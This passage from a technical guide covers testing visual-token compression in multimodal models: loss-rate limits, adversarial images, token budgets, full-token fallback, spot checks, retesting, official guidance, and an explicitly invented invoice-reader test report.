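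Like the earlier interval for losses, the rule counts only items that the full-token model answers correctly. Those items must be independent and resemble real requests, so ten questions about each of 300 invoices don't count as 3,000 independent items. If the tester changes the compressor to fix a failure, the next test needs new items.

Some limits are too strict for any practical test. If the hospital could accept only one such misread label a year, it would have to test about 780,000 labels without a loss. The hospital would do better to process labels with full tokens and have a person or a barcode scanner check them.

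### Why the rule does not cover adversarial images

The rule of three estimates how often a failure occurs among images drawn at random from the same source as the test images, but an attacker doesn't draw images at random. If only one possible alteration in a billion breaks an answer, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can search for it and then use it repeatedly.

If 300 adversarial images cause no failures, the 1% limit on the failure rate applies only to images made by the same method with the same settings. An attacker could use a better method, such as one adapted to the system's defences.

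For adversarial images, the deployer should consider what a single wrong answer could cause. If it could release a payment or unlock a door, the system needs a safeguard outside the model, such as confirmation from a second source.

### What a deployer can change

**A larger token budget** is the simplest change, but it can remove most of the speedup. On TextVQA with LLaVA-1.5, DivPrune needed 85 tokens for 90% preservation and 297 for 95%, and its speedup fell from 1.53x to 1.20x. FastV needed a smaller increase, from 62 tokens to 142, and its speedup fell only from 1.51x to 1.41x.

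A larger token budget may not help when the scores are biased, because the extra tokens it keeps can be padding or background. It also doesn't remove all of the adversarial weakness. In the CIRA study, Li and colleagues still found compression-specific failures at 192 tokens, the largest budget they tested.

Another compressor may preserve more correct answers at the same token budget, but the choice should depend on that budget. In the PAA-Bench results for LLaVA-NeXT, DART preserved slightly more correct answers than SparseVLM at 640 tokens (96.1% vs. 95.8%) but far fewer at 160 (85.9% vs. 93.2%).

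The main cost is a complete new test, since rerunning only the old failures would show the improvements and miss the new losses.

**Full tokens for high-stakes requests**, or full-token fallback, removes the errors that compression causes on those requests. If a share h of requests uses full tokens and compression makes the others s times faster, the overall speedup is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a compressor doubles the speed, sending 10% of requests to full-token inference reduces the overall speedup to 1.8x, and sending 30% reduces it to 1.5x. The speedup will be lower still if the high-stakes images are large documents that take longer than average.

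Fallback to the full-token model fails when the system does not recognise a high-stakes request. The rule for recognising one should use information that does not come from the compressed model, such as the type of document or the field requested. For example, if a company uses full tokens for invoices above £10,000 but relies on the compressed model to read the amount, a £12,000 invoice misread as £1,200 will not be processed with full tokens. Fallback also does not correct the full-token model's own errors.

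**Spot checks** rerun a random sample of past requests without token compression and compare the answers. Rerunning 1% of requests adds little computation, and the reruns can wait until traffic is low. However, the deployer has to store the sampled images, and a person has to judge the answers that differ.

Spot checks find errors only after users have received them, and they take a long time to find rare ones. If compression breaks one request in 5,000, a deployer who reruns 100 requests a day would need about 150 days to have a 95% chance of finding even one case. A deployer who checks more of the high-stakes requests will find serious errors sooner. Spot checks also miss any error that both versions of the model make.

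The sample must include busy periods, when the system may use a smaller token budget. Testers should compare the full-token answer with the answer the user received, because rerunning the compressed model at night might use more tokens than the original run.

### When to test again

Any change to an entry in the deployment record, including a new version of the serving software or the model files, is a reason to retest. For a small update, the tester can begin by running a fixed set of a few hundred items and comparing the answers with those from before the update. A change of model, compressor or budget needs the full test.

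A change in how the system is used is also a reason to retest it, even if the software stays the same. For example, a system tested on scanned invoices may start to receive phone photographs or invoices in another language. A newly published attack on the same compressor or encoder is a reason to repeat the adversarial test.

Spot checks can trigger an investigation when the number of losses reaches a set threshold. If the accepted loss rate is 2% of requests, 1,000 reruns should find about 20 losses. A threshold of 30 would cause a false alarm about 2% of the time, while a true loss rate of 4% would usually produce more than 30 losses. A single serious error should trigger an investigation regardless of the total.

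An operator using a hosted model may not know when the provider changes something. Running the fixed set every week or month can reveal a change, but there is no established interval. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the best monitoring frequency as an open question.

### Official guidance on the deployed configuration

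Official guidance supports testing the system as users will receive it, but only in general terms. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the US standards institute is revising, calls for evidence of performance in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". It also calls on organisations to show that "the AI system to be deployed" is valid, reliable and safe, that the remaining risk is within their tolerance, and that they monitor the system in production.

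NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, suggests defining acceptable limits for performance, including the distribution of errors, and planning what to do if the system exceeds them. It also suggests comparing performance before and after deployment. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by a US privacy group, notes that the playbook also suggests documenting how the test setting differs from the deployment environment.

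NAAIMES gives the most specific advice, which is to record the provider and any known serving details, such as context length and quantisation, because providers may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities". It also warns that a provider's configuration changes can degrade a model in ways that overall results may not reveal. Adding a compressor is one such change, though these passages do not name visual-token compression.

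NAAIMES recommends comparing a model's results on a small exploratory set with published scores to catch degradation. The suggested two to five items are far too few for this purpose. Even if the full-token model would get all five right, a compressor that loses one right answer in twenty would show no loss 77% of the time. The guidance covers neither adversarial testing nor the interpretation of results, so it gives no acceptable loss rate.

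More detailed guidance was still in draft in 2026. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on benchmark tests of language models. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented a draft method for designing assessments for particular uses, including those of multimodal models.

### A test report for an invented deployment

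The company, the system and all the figures in this report are invented. The upper limits are one-sided 95% limits, as in the rule of three.

**Invoice reader: test of visual-token compression**

| | |
|---|---|
| **Use** | Reads 20,000 supplier invoices a month; a clerk approves each payment |
| **Requests** | Ten separate questions per invoice: eight ordinary fields, the bank account number and a box around the total |
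| **Settings tested** | All tokens; 40% of tokens; 25% of tokens, proposed for busy hours |
| **Limits set before the test** | Speedup of at least 1.3; losses below 2% for ordinary fields and boxes; losses below 0.1% for account numbers |
| **Test items** | Recent invoices, with one question per invoice in each test |

| Test | Right with all tokens | Lost under compression | Upper limit | Result |
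|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fields, 40% of tokens | 1,900 of 2,000 | 19 (1.0%) | 1.5% | Pass |
| Ordinary fields, 25% of tokens | 1,900 of 2,000 | 76 (4.0%) | 4.8% | Fail |
| Box around the total, 40% of tokens | 700 of 800 | 35 (5.0%) | 6.6% | Fail |
| Account number, 40% of tokens | 3,200 of 3,400 | 4 (0.13%) | 0.29% | Fail |

**Chance variation:** A second full-token run lost 2 of the 1,900 right answers on ordinary fields.

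**Grave errors:** At the observed rate, compression would cause about 24 wrong account numbers a month.

Keeping 40% of the tokens cut the average time per question at normal load from 0.80 to 0.50 seconds, a speedup of 1.6. With full tokens for account numbers and boxes, the average is 0.56 seconds, a speedup of 1.4, which meets the limit.

Testers altered images of 460 invoices that the model had read correctly both with all visual tokens and with 40% of them. The model then misread 41 of the altered invoices (8.9%) with 40% of the tokens but still read them correctly with all tokens. Random noise of the same strength caused 6 such failures (1.3%). Suppliers upload their own images, so an attack is possible.

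**Not tested:** Phone photographs, invoices in languages other than English, and free-text requests, which users cannot send.

**Decision:** The company may use compression for the eight ordinary fields, on these conditions:

1. The budget stays at 40%, even in busy hours.
2. Account numbers and boxes use full tokens.
3. A clerk confirms every new or changed account number with the supplier by phone, using a number already on file.
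4. The team reruns 1,600 ordinary questions a month with full tokens, each from a different invoice. The tested loss rate would give about 15 losses, and 25 or more will trigger a full retest.
5. The team also retests after any change to the deployment record and before accepting a new type of document.
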